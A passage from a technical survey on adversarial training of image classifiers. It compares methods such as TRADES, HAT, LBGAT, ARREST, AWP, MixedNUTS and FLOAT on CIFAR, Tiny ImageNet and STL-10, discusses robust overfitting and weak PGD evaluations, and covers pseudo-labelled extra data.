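These figures exclude a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. The distance in every row is more than twice the budget. On CIFAR-10, an attacker would need a budget of about 27/255 to make two images of different classes identical, which is over three times the usual 8/255.

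Yang and colleagues then prove that separated classes allow a perfect classifier. Let $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ be the set of all possible images of class $i$, and give each image the label of the nearest set:

$$g(x)=\arg\min_i\ \mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

If images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, an image that moves by less than $r$ stays closer to its own class than to any other, so its label can't change. "A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" concludes that the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and isn't intrinsic to image classification.

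The measurements support that conclusion less well than they seem to, because the toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though no classifier can be both accurate and robust on it. In the numerical case above, two examples of different classes differ in 10,000 noisy features, and they almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one. Even in a sample as large as CIFAR-10, the closest pair would be about 70 times the attacker's budget apart. Yang and colleagues point out that the toy classes do overlap in principle, because the noise is unbounded, but a search through a finite sample wouldn't reveal the overlap.

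The distance between the closest pair is even less informative for a small dataset. Removing images never reduces this distance and can increase it, so a bird collection with 30 photographs per species will look well separated whether or not the species are easy to tell apart. The classifier in the proof also requires the full set of possible images in each class, which no dataset contains.

Their experiments with real networks are more useful. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, they compared accuracy on the training images with accuracy on the test images:

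| Training method | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | White-box PGD-10, training images | White-box PGD-10, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |

The adversarially trained network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, and most of them even under attack, but it makes more mistakes on new images. Adding dropout raised its clean test accuracy to 85.20% and left its robust accuracy about the same. On the house numbers, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05% and robust accuracy from 54.17% to 57.90%. At least part of the loss in clean accuracy is therefore ordinary overfitting that better training can reduce. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that work on new images,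 and stresses the amount of training data.

### Network size

A robust classifier may also need a more complicated boundary between classes than one that is accurate only on clean images, and a small network may be unable to represent it. When Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained very small networks, some of them gave every image the same label, although the same networks worked well with ordinary training.

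Even among networks that do learn, wider ones seem to lose less clean accuracy. At 8/255, the narrow CIFAR-10 network of Tsipras and colleagues lost 12.6 points, while Mądry and colleagues' version, with layers about ten times as wide, lost 7.9. The results come from different papers, but both used the same basic design and a similar attack during training.

Limited network size can't fully explain the drop in clean accuracy, since Yang and colleagues' network fit its training images almost perfectly, with and without an attack. But a developer who chooses a very small network to avoid overfitting a small dataset may lose more clean accuracy in adversarial training.

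Two theoretical results from 2026 address how much of the loss in clean accuracy would remain with unlimited data. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, consider two classes and a classifier that can draw any boundary. They compare the best boundary without an attacker to the best boundary with one. Under mild conditions on the data, the two are at most a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$ apart, where $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget, or a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the boundary without an attacker is smooth. Because a small budget moves the boundary only slightly, it should cause only a small loss of clean accuracy.

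*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for a simplified transformer that classifies points from two Gaussian clouds, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount even with infinite data, except in a special case. This is compatible with the previous result, though it sounds like the opposite, because the fixed amount depends on the perturbation budget and may be small when the budget is small. Together, the results suggest that unlimited data would shrink the drop in clean accuracy but not always remove it.

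Neither result is very informative about datasets of a few thousand photographs. Morris and colleagues extend their guarantee to finite datasets, but even their rough estimate of the ideal requirement is about $1/\varepsilon^{d}$ examples. Taken literally for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that number has more than 4,600 digits. Real images must have a great deal of structure that the theorem doesn't use, because otherwise nobody could train a robust network.

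### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, developers usually train for as long as they can because test accuracy rarely gets worse. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising to the end, while robust accuracy on the test images peaks and then falls. They named this *robust overfitting*.

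On CIFAR-10 the peak came shortly after epoch 100 of 200, when the training schedule cut the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value. The table compares the network at its peak and at the end of training. The attack is white-box PGD with a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy, peak | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, peak | Clean accuracy, end |
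|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

Stopping training when robust accuracy peaked raised it by 8 points on CIFAR-10, enough to match newer, more complicated methods of the time. Weight decay, mixing images together and cutting out patches all helped less than stopping early. Larger networks did better at their peak but overfitted just as much afterwards.

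Robust overfitting doesn't explain the loss of clean accuracy. On three of the four datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so stopping early lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 points. On ImageNet, both fell, though the final figures varied a lot from one epoch to the next.

A larger perturbation budget makes overfitting worse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks at budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 and found much milder overfitting at 2/255. Overfitting almost vanished when *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) added 20 million generated images to CIFAR-10, so a shortage of images is at least part of the cause. Without the generated images, the best network appeared around epoch 86 of 400.

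Early stopping is also harder with a small dataset, because finding the peak in robust accuracy requires holding back training images. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and came within 0.2 points of the best robust accuracy. On Flowers-102, 1,000 images would be half the training set. With only 100 images held back, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, which could easily hide much of an 8-point decline.

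### What happens with fewer images

CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, and adversarial training seems to lower clean accuracy far more there. Rice and colleagues' adversarially trained network ended at 54.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, whereas Shahriar's from-scratch network reached 76.03% with ordinary training. The gap is about 22 points, compared with 8 points for Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10. This is only a rough estimate, since the two CIFAR-100 networks had different architectures and image sizes. CIFAR-100 also has ten times as many classes, which makes it harder regardless of the number of images. The contrast disappears when measured by the relative increase in errors, which was about 2.6-fold on CIFAR-10 and 1.9-fold on CIFAR-100.

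Experiments that vary only the number of images give clearer evidence. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) used artificial images of letters in different fonts, which are easy to produce in large numbers. Adversarial training needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the clean accuracy of ordinary training. Raghunathan and colleagues similarly found on CIFAR-10 that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training was widest with the fewest labelled images.

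Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on small subsets sometimes improved clean accuracy, and that it fell behind ordinary training only as they added more images. The benefit was clearest on handwritten digits. They explain it as a form of data augmentation, in which training on attacked images makes the network insensitive to changes that don't affect the correct label. The threshold in the linear classifier suggests another reason. In a small training set, many pixels correlate with the label by chance. Ordinary training gives these pixels weight, while adversarial training discards the weakest of them.

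Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) cite a proof by Min and others (2020) that, for small perturbations, the gap in clean error can first grow and then shrink as data are added. Two experiments could therefore find opposite trends if they covered different parts of that curve or used perturbation budgets with different turning points.

Tsipras and colleagues found that, with few training images, adversarial training benefited clean accuracy less on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet than on the digits. Restricted ImageNet is the dataset they tested that most resembles a collection of bird or flower photographs. They suggest that ignoring small pixel changes may matter less for recognising objects in photographs. A developer with a few thousand photographs has good reason to expect adversarial training from scratch to lower clean accuracy, especially at 8/255.

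## Training objectives that recover clean accuracy

A developer who trains adversarially from scratch can recover some clean accuracy without new images by changing the loss, the weights or the final output. The results below are for a white-box attacker with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Robust accuracy means accuracy under AutoAttack unless another attack is named.

How large a gain looks depends on the baseline. Because of robust overfitting, plain adversarial training is easy to beat if it runs to the last epoch. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, avoided this by keeping the weights from the epoch with the best accuracy under PGD-10. Their averages over three runs make a demanding baseline:

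| Plain adversarial training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.92% | 46.74% | 56.56% | 25.02% | 46.32% | 17.07% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% | 50.96% | 59.95% | 27.27% | 47.79% | 20.00% |

*Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2023) lists a plain CIFAR-10 baseline of 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy for a WideResNet with 34 layers and ten times the usual number of channels. This baseline is 7 points less robust than Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10, which has the same width but 28 layers, at nearly the same clean accuracy, so almost any new method will look good compared with it.

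### TRADES

Plain adversarial training shows the network only attacked images. TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, uses the unaltered images too and gives each kind its own job. It starts from an identity:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for the attacker to push them across. Reducing either the clean error or the boundary error can increase the other. Suppose the images are points on a line, and the correct label alternates between two classes every $\epsilon$ units. A perfect classifier has no clean error, but an attacker can flip every answer. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong on half the points, but no attack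 can increase its error.

TRADES replaces both errors with smooth quantities that gradient descent can reduce:

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}D\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, $D$ measures how far the attacker can move the network's class probabilities from their values on that image. This term ignores the true label, so it can be small even when the network misclassifies the image, as long as the attack barely changes the probabilities. The attack inside the loss is PGD, which starts from a small random change, as does the backbone attack of Arakelyan and colleagues.

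The constant $\beta$ sets how much stability counts. Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten values of it. Robust accuracy here is under PGD with 20 steps, not AutoAttack:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
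| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

As $\beta$ increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and reduces clean accuracy by 4, while raising it from 3 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only one point and reduces clean accuracy by two. A developer who cares mostly about clean accuracy can therefore use a small $\beta$, though the network will be much easier to attack.

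It is less clear whether TRADES improves on plain adversarial training or only exchanges one kind of accuracy for the other. In Wang and colleagues' runs with ResNet-18, it lost 3 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and gained 1 point of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it was slightly worse on both. It was clearly better only with WideResNet-28-10 on Tiny ImageNet, where clean accuracy rose from 47.79% to 51.14% at the same robust accuracy. TRADES is best understood as a way to adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy, and several of the methods below use its loss as a component.

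### Reducing excessive margins

The margin of an image is its distance from the decision boundary. A margin slightly larger than the attacker's budget is enough, and any more adds no protection against that attacker. *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) reports that adversarial training pushes the boundary much too far in some of the directions an attacker would take, and attributes part of the lost clean accuracy to this. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same excess and uses a teacher network to limit it.

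Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds a third term to the TRADES loss:

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,D\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)+\gamma\,L\big(f(x+2\delta),\tilde y\big)$$

Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) first trains a second network normally on the same dataset. At each step it computes the perturbation $\delta$ as usual, then doubles it to make a helper image, $x+2\delta$. The helper's label $\tilde y$ is the normally trained network's prediction for the attacked image $x+\delta$. If that network classifies an attacked dog image as a cat, HAT trains the robust network to output "dog" at $x+\delta$ and "cat" at $x+2\delta$. The "cat" label is deliberately wrong, since a person would still see a dog in both images. It places the decision boundary between one and two perturbation budgets from $x$. A HAT network should therefore do badly against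 an attacker with twice the budget, although a standard test at 8/255 won't reveal this.

The code repository, *Helper-based Adversarial Training*, lists results without baselines. Set beside Wang and colleagues' plain ResNet-18, they look like this:

| Dataset | Plain, clean | Plain, robust | HAT, clean | HAT, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.92% | 46.74% | 84.90% | 49.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.56% | 25.02% | 59.19% | 23.75% |
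| Tiny ImageNet | 46.32% | 17.07% | 52.60% | 18.14% |

HAT improves both clean and robust accuracy on two datasets, but on CIFAR-100 it improves one and reduces the other. The CIFAR-100 figures for HAT come from Wang and colleagues' survey of earlier work. The 6-point rise in clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, where the network is a close variant of ResNet-18, is probably real. Differences of one or two points between results from different groups' code are weak evidence, because two groups' plain ResNet-18 baselines on CIFAR-10 differ by 2.5 points of robust accuracy.

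Wang and colleagues found something similar when they looked at the training images instead of the boundary. They picked out the images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with only a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training perturbations on these images raised clean accuracy and hardly changed the network's robustness, while weakening them on all the other images ruined its robustness. Full-strength attacks on the borderline images therefore seem to complicate the boundary with little gain in robustness.

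Their method, RAAT, uses weaker perturbations on borderline images and adds a second idea. It makes two altered copies of each photograph, $x_1$ and $x_2$ (cropped or flipped differently, say), attacks each to get $x_1'$ and $x_2'$, and blends the results. The network's output on the blend should then match the blend of its outputs on the unattacked copies:

$$f\big(\lambda x_1'+(1-\lambda)x_2'\big)\approx\lambda f(x_1)+(1-\lambda)f(x_2)$$

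With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, RAAT reached 58.53% clean and 25.65% robust accuracy, both higher than the plain baseline. Cons-AT, an older method, achieved most of the same gain in the same experiment, with identical clean accuracy and 25.39% robust accuracy. It only requires the network to agree on two attacked copies of an image. RAAT's 0.26-point advantage in robust accuracy is smaller than the typical variation between runs.

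### Guidance from a normally trained network

A normally trained network already has the clean accuracy that adversarial training throws away, so the robust network can learn from it. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, train two networks side by side from random weights. The clean network $f_c$ trains only on unaltered images. The robust network $f_r$ trains only on attacked ones, and it never uses the labels in its own loss. Its target is the list of class scores that the clean network gives the unattacked image:

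$$\lVert f_r(x+\delta)-f_c(x)\rVert_2^2+L\big(f_c(x),y\big)$$

Training updates both networks to reduce the first term, so the clean network also shifts towards decision boundaries that a robust network can copy. The method, called LBGAT, can also include the stability term from TRADES.

Cui and colleagues argue that class scores carry information that labels lack. A normally trained network may mistake a dog for a cat, but hardly ever for a truck, and its scores show which classes are similar. Their ablation gives this some support. Adding the ordinary label loss back to the robust network's training lowered its accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 from 57.55% to 55.50% and barely changed its clean accuracy.

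Suzuki and colleagues take a different route to the same end. Their method, ARREST, first trains a network normally for 100 epochs on the target dataset, then trains the same network adversarially for 20. Nothing comes from ImageNet, so this still counts as learning from scratch. During the adversarial phase, a frozen copy of the normal network acts as a guide, and the loss is

$$L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)+\lambda\,d\big(h(x+\delta),h_0(x)\big)$$

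where $h$ is the activations of the last layer before pooling, $h_0$ is the same layer in the frozen copy, and $d$ is one minus the absolute cosine between them. The penalty resembles DELTA's, except that the network under training sees the attacked image while its guide sees the clean one.

ARREST adds a safeguard called noisy replay. If the network's activations on an unaltered photograph have drifted more than 30 degrees from the guide's, ARREST skips the attack for that image and adds random noise of the same maximum size. Replaying the unaltered image instead did not make the network any more robust. Noisy replay runs only for the first 10 of the 20 epochs.

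Every network in this table uses the 34-layer wide architecture. The ARREST and plain adversarial rows come from Suzuki and colleagues, and the others come from Cui and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.80% | 0% | 78.76% | 0% |
| Plain adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% | 59.59% | 22.86% |
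| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 48.11% | 62.37% | 22.24% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 52.64% | 56.50% | 26.87% |
| LBGAT | 88.22% | 52.86% | 70.03% | 27.05% |
| LBGAT with stability term, β = 6 | 81.98% | 53.14% | 60.43% | 29.34% |
| ARREST | 90.24% | 50.20% | 73.05% | 24.32% |

LBGAT's results on CIFAR-100 are the clearest case of clean accuracy rising without a loss of robustness. LBGAT has 13.5 points more clean accuracy than the stronger version of TRADES, at the same robustness. The plain baseline in the table is weak, but a better one, Wang and colleagues' 28-layer network, reached 59.95% clean and 27.27% robust accuracy. LBGAT still leads it by 10 points of clean accuracy, with almost no loss of robust accuracy.

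ARREST raises clean accuracy further but loses some robust accuracy. Compared with the same 28-layer baseline, it gains 13 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and loses 3 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it gains almost 3 points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy.

Guidance helps far more on CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class, than on CIFAR-10. That is encouraging for small datasets, but the guide has to learn from the same few images. A network trained normally from scratch on the 4,000 action photographs reaches only about 52% clean accuracy, and a robust network that imitates it is unlikely to do much better. On Tiny ImageNet, Cui and colleagues report 47.80% clean and 14.31% robust accuracy for LBGAT, against 30.65% and 6.81% for their plain baseline. These results are weak evidence of how much guidance helps with less data, because the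 baseline was so low and because they shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels and tested only with PGD-20.

Which part of ARREST does the work? On CIFAR-10, with the 34-layer network:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Similarity to the normal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% | 0.255 |
| Normal weights as the starting point | 87.54% | 48.74% | 0.753 |
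| The same, with the guide | 88.52% | 50.20% | 0.894 |
| The same, with noisy replay but no guide | 88.94% | 48.63% | 0.764 |
| All three | 90.24% | 50.20% | 0.901 |

Similarity is the average cosine between the two networks' activations on clean images. Suzuki and colleagues interpret the similarity of 0.255 as a sign that adversarial training produces very different features. This is weak evidence, because two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same features in different units and still have low similarity. The starting point alone triples the similarity but adds only 0.4 points of clean accuracy. The guide and noisy replay provide most of the benefit, and they work better together than their separate gains would suggest.

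ARREST is also fairly cheap. Its 100 normal epochs take only about as much computation as nine adversarial ones.

### Perturbing the weights

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is aimed at robust overfitting, not at clean accuracy. It attacks the weights as well as the image:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The weight change $v$ in each layer is limited to a small fraction of the size of that layer's weights. The developer computes the attacked images, shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and then undoes the shift before updating the weights. The aim, as in sharpness-aware minimization, is to keep the loss low when the weights shift slightly.

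Suzuki and colleagues list 85.57% clean and 54.04% robust accuracy for AWP on CIFAR-10, and 60.38% and 28.86% on CIFAR-100. AWP's robust accuracy is 10 points higher than their plain baseline's on CIFAR-10 and 6 points higher on CIFAR-100. Those gains shrink to about 3 and 1.6 points against Wang and colleagues' baseline, which uses a shallower network but stops training at a better time. AWP's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also 2 points lower than that baseline's. Stopping early therefore provides much of the same benefit as AWP. AWP also combines well with other methods. For example, adding it to ARREST on CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy only slightly.

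### Combining an accurate network with a robust one

A developer could also train one accurate network and one robust network and use both. The simplest way to combine them is to choose one at random for each image. With Cui and colleagues' ordinary and TRADES networks (β = 6) on CIFAR-100, choosing each with equal probability would give 67.6% clean accuracy and at least 13.4% robust accuracy. Any more sophisticated method should beat that, and LBGAT does so easily with a single network.

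A better mixture averages the two networks' class probabilities:

$$p(x)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{accurate}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}(x)$$

Suppose that under attack the robust network still gives the correct class a lead of $m$ over every other class. The accurate network can favour a wrong class by at most 1, so the mixture keeps the right answer whenever

$$\alpha m>1-\alpha$$

With $\alpha=0.75$, a lead of just over one third is enough. On clean images, the accurate network can determine the prediction whenever the robust network has low confidence. Mixing therefore works well if the robust network has high confidence when it is right, even under attack, and low confidence when it is wrong.

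*Adaptive smoothing*, the earlier method of this kind, trains a third network to set $\alpha$ for each image. *MixedNUTS* (2024) drops the third network and keeps $\alpha$ fixed. It transforms the robust network's scores with a formula that raises the confidence of confident answers relative to less confident ones. *MixedNUTS* finds the formula's three constants by grid search. The transformation barely changes the robust network's own accuracy.

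| Mixture | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | 83.08% | 41.80% |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS has 7.86 points more clean accuracy and 0.87 points less robust accuracy than its robust network alone. These figures are far above the others because MixedNUTS combines much stronger networks. The accurate networks were pre-trained on large datasets, the robust ones were the leaders on RobustBench, and the CIFAR-10 mixture has 499.5 million weights, more than 40 times as many as a ResNet-18. Such networks are not available to someone training from scratch on a few thousand images. Mixing requires no further training of either network, so trying it with weaker ones would take little extra compute, but it is unknown how well a robust network's confidence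 separates right answers from wrong ones after training on so few images.

FLOAT puts both modes into one network. Kundu, Pedram and colleagues (2022), in *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-off*, add noise to the weights of each layer $l$ when the network handles attacked images:

$$\hat\theta^{\,l}=\theta^{\,l}+\lambda\,\alpha^{l}\,\eta^{\,l}$$

The noise $\eta^l$ is random, with the same spread as the layer's weights, and training adjusts its strength $\alpha^l$. Half of each batch is clean images with $\lambda=0$, and half is attacked images with $\lambda=1$. The two halves use separate normalisation layers, which rescale the activations, because clean and attacked images produce activations with different averages and spreads. After training, the user can set the noise scale $\lambda$ anywhere between 0 and 1 and choose the value at which the network switches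 normalisation layers. FLOAT trains up to 1.43 times as fast as an earlier method, which added extra layers to make the network adjustable.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 trained with FLOAT had 94.83% clean and 22.52% robust accuracy at the clean setting, and 89.1% and 56.71% at the robust setting. The user can therefore trade clean accuracy for robustness after training instead of before it. The robust figures don't come from AutoAttack, and PGD may be too weak here because random noise in the weights makes the gradient noisy. Kundu and colleagues also ran a variant of AutoAttack for randomised networks on CIFAR-10. This variant averages the gradient over many draws of the noise but leaves out two of the four attacks. Against it, FLOAT was still more robust than plain adversarial training, with similar or better clean accuracy.

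FLOAT is also one of the few of these methods tested on a truly small dataset, STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training photographs, 500 for each of ten classes. Kundu and colleagues report that the robust setting gives clean accuracy up to 6.96% higher than plain adversarial training of the same network, but they don't report an AutoAttack result. The adjustable setting also assumes that the user knows when attacks are likely, because the network has little robustness at the clean setting.

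### Gains that disappear under stronger attacks

The gains from all these methods may come from weak tests such as PGD, and the field's history gives good reason to suspect this. Zhang, Xing and colleagues list five CIFAR-10 defences that worked by hiding or scrambling the gradient. When other researchers designed attacks around each defence, robust accuracy fell to between 0% and 15%.

Changed losses fail less dramatically, but some of their gains do vanish. MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to images the network misclassifies, is a good example. Wang and colleagues tested it with a ResNet-18 alongside RAAT++, a version of their own method that builds on MART:

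| Method | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD-10 | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, PGD-10 | Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56.56% | 29.27% | 25.02% | 46.32% | 21.75% | 17.07% |
| MART | 49.83% | 30.60% | 25.00% | 39.70% | 22.98% | 17.18% |
| RAAT | 58.53% | 29.87% | 25.65% | 46.77% | 22.63% | 17.88% |
| RAAT++ | 53.12% | 31.43% | 25.32% | 41.69% | 22.92% | 17.21% |

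A developer who chose between these methods by PGD accuracy alone would pick MART or RAAT++, the two worst. MART loses almost 7 points of clean accuracy on each dataset and gains robustness only under PGD-10, not under AutoAttack. RAAT++ has the highest PGD accuracy on CIFAR-100, 2 points above the plain baseline, but under AutoAttack its lead is only 0.3 points.

LBGAT's robustness gains also shrink under AutoAttack. With the stability term, its lead over TRADES on CIFAR-100 falls from 4.6 points under PGD-20 to 2.5 under AutoAttack. Without that term, the lead falls from 2 points to 0.2. Its gain in clean accuracy, which was the aim of the method, is unaffected because clean accuracy is measured without an attack. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines training runs in which TRADES appears more robust than it is, which is a reason to treat the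 β table above as a guide to the trend and not to exact values.

Some methods that seem to improve on the baseline lose too much robustness for the clean accuracy they gain when tested with AutoAttack. GAIRAT and MMA treat borderline images in opposite ways: GAIRAT gives them more weight, while MMA gives them smaller perturbations. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, they reach 58.43% and 60.60% clean accuracy, but their robust accuracy is 17.54% and 18.40%, about 7 points below the plain baseline.

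### The newest objectives

The gains in 2025 and 2026 have been small. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) smooths training by interpolating between the weights of successive epochs. On CIFAR-100, its ResNet-18 had 26.09% robust accuracy, almost 2 points above the best of the four older methods it retrained. Wang and colleagues' plain baseline is only about 1 point less robust and has slightly higher clean accuracy.

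Wang and colleagues also added their method to ReBAT, a strong 2023 method that already averages weights during training, and compared the result with published figures for a variant of ResNet-18:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training with weight averaging | 83.50% | 49.89% | 57.26% | 25.83% |
| ReBAT (2023) | 82.09% | 50.72% | 56.13% | 27.60% |
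| RPAT (2025) | 82.27% | 50.75% | 56.43% | 27.63% |
| RAAT added to ReBAT (2026) | 82.76% | 51.65% | 56.92% | 28.08% |

The 2026 combination improves on ReBAT in every column. Compared with simple weight averaging, it is about 2 points more robust and slightly less accurate on clean images, so this line of work has mostly improved robustness.

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) derives a new loss and tests it on CIFAR-100 with a 70-layer wide network and no extra images. Training with this loss gave 63.10% clean and 31.05% robust accuracy, which are 2.54 and 1.12 points higher than TRADES on the same network.

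None of these matches the older guidance methods on clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, RAAT has 59.89% clean and 27.81% robust accuracy with a 28-layer wide network, while LBGAT, from 2020, has 70.03% and 27.05% with a 34-layer one. Wang and colleagues rank methods by the mean of the two accuracies, but their comparison tables include neither LBGAT nor ARREST. The mean would be 43.9% for RAAT and 48.5% for LBGAT. Guidance from a normally trained network is still the best-supported choice for developers who want to keep as much clean accuracy as possible without extra data.

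## Extra and generated images

Adding training images raises both the clean and the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network, often by more than a better loss function does. Unless stated otherwise, the robust accuracies below are measured against a white-box attacker using AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

### Why adversarial training gains more from extra images

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added 500,000 photographs to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The extra photographs raised clean accuracy by only 0.4 points with ordinary training. Adversarial training on the enlarged set gave 7 points higher accuracy under PGD than TRADES on the original images, and almost 5 points higher clean accuracy.

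Ordinary training already gets about 96% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, so it has little left to gain from extra images. Robust learning also needs more examples than ordinary learning does.

The extra images don't need human labels. Take the averaging classifier from Schmidt and colleagues' model again, and write each example as $x_i=y_i\theta^*+\varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise. With guessed labels $\tilde y_i$ in place of the true ones, its weights become

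$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde y_i x_i=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde y_i y_i\Big)\theta^*+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde y_i\varepsilon_i$$

The bracket equals 1 if every guess is right and 0.8 if a tenth of them are wrong. In either case, the noise term shrinks as $n$ grows. In the earlier numerical example, a classifier trained on one labelled example could label the other 24 almost without error. Even if a tenth of the guesses were wrong at random, about 39 examples would be as useful as 25 correctly labelled ones.

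### Real photographs with guessed labels

Carmon and colleagues took extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part. They trained a classifier to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes plus an eleventh, "none of these", and used its scores to select 50,000 images for each of the ten classes, leaving out any close to a test image. They then used an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 to give each selected image a *pseudo-label*, and trained a new network with the TRADES loss on these 500,000 images and the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

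According to RobustBench, the resulting network has 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% robust accuracy, the latter about 6 points higher than the original TRADES network's. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, also from 2019, used the same source of unlabelled images, and its network has 56.03% robust accuracy.

SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, comes with 531,000 extra labelled images, so Carmon and colleagues could compare training on guessed labels with training on true ones. Under PGD with a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with guessed labels and 86.4% with true labels, so the extra images gave almost all of the benefit even without their true labels.

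They also trained a network with only 8,000 of the CIFAR-10 labels (800 per class) and the 500,000 unlabelled images. It was more robust than one trained on all 50,000 labelled images alone. The method still helped when half of the extra images were irrelevant. A developer with a few labelled bird photographs and many unlabelled ones could try the same approach, though most small datasets have far fewer than 800 labels per class.

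### Augmentation with weight averaging

A developer without any extra pictures can alter the existing ones, which is called augmentation. Small shifts and mirror images are standard. Rice and colleagues had found that stronger alterations helped adversarial training less than early stopping did, but Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, got them to work by adding weight averaging. They kept a running average $\theta'$ and updated it from the current weights $\theta$ at each training step:

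$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\theta'+(1-\tau)\theta$$

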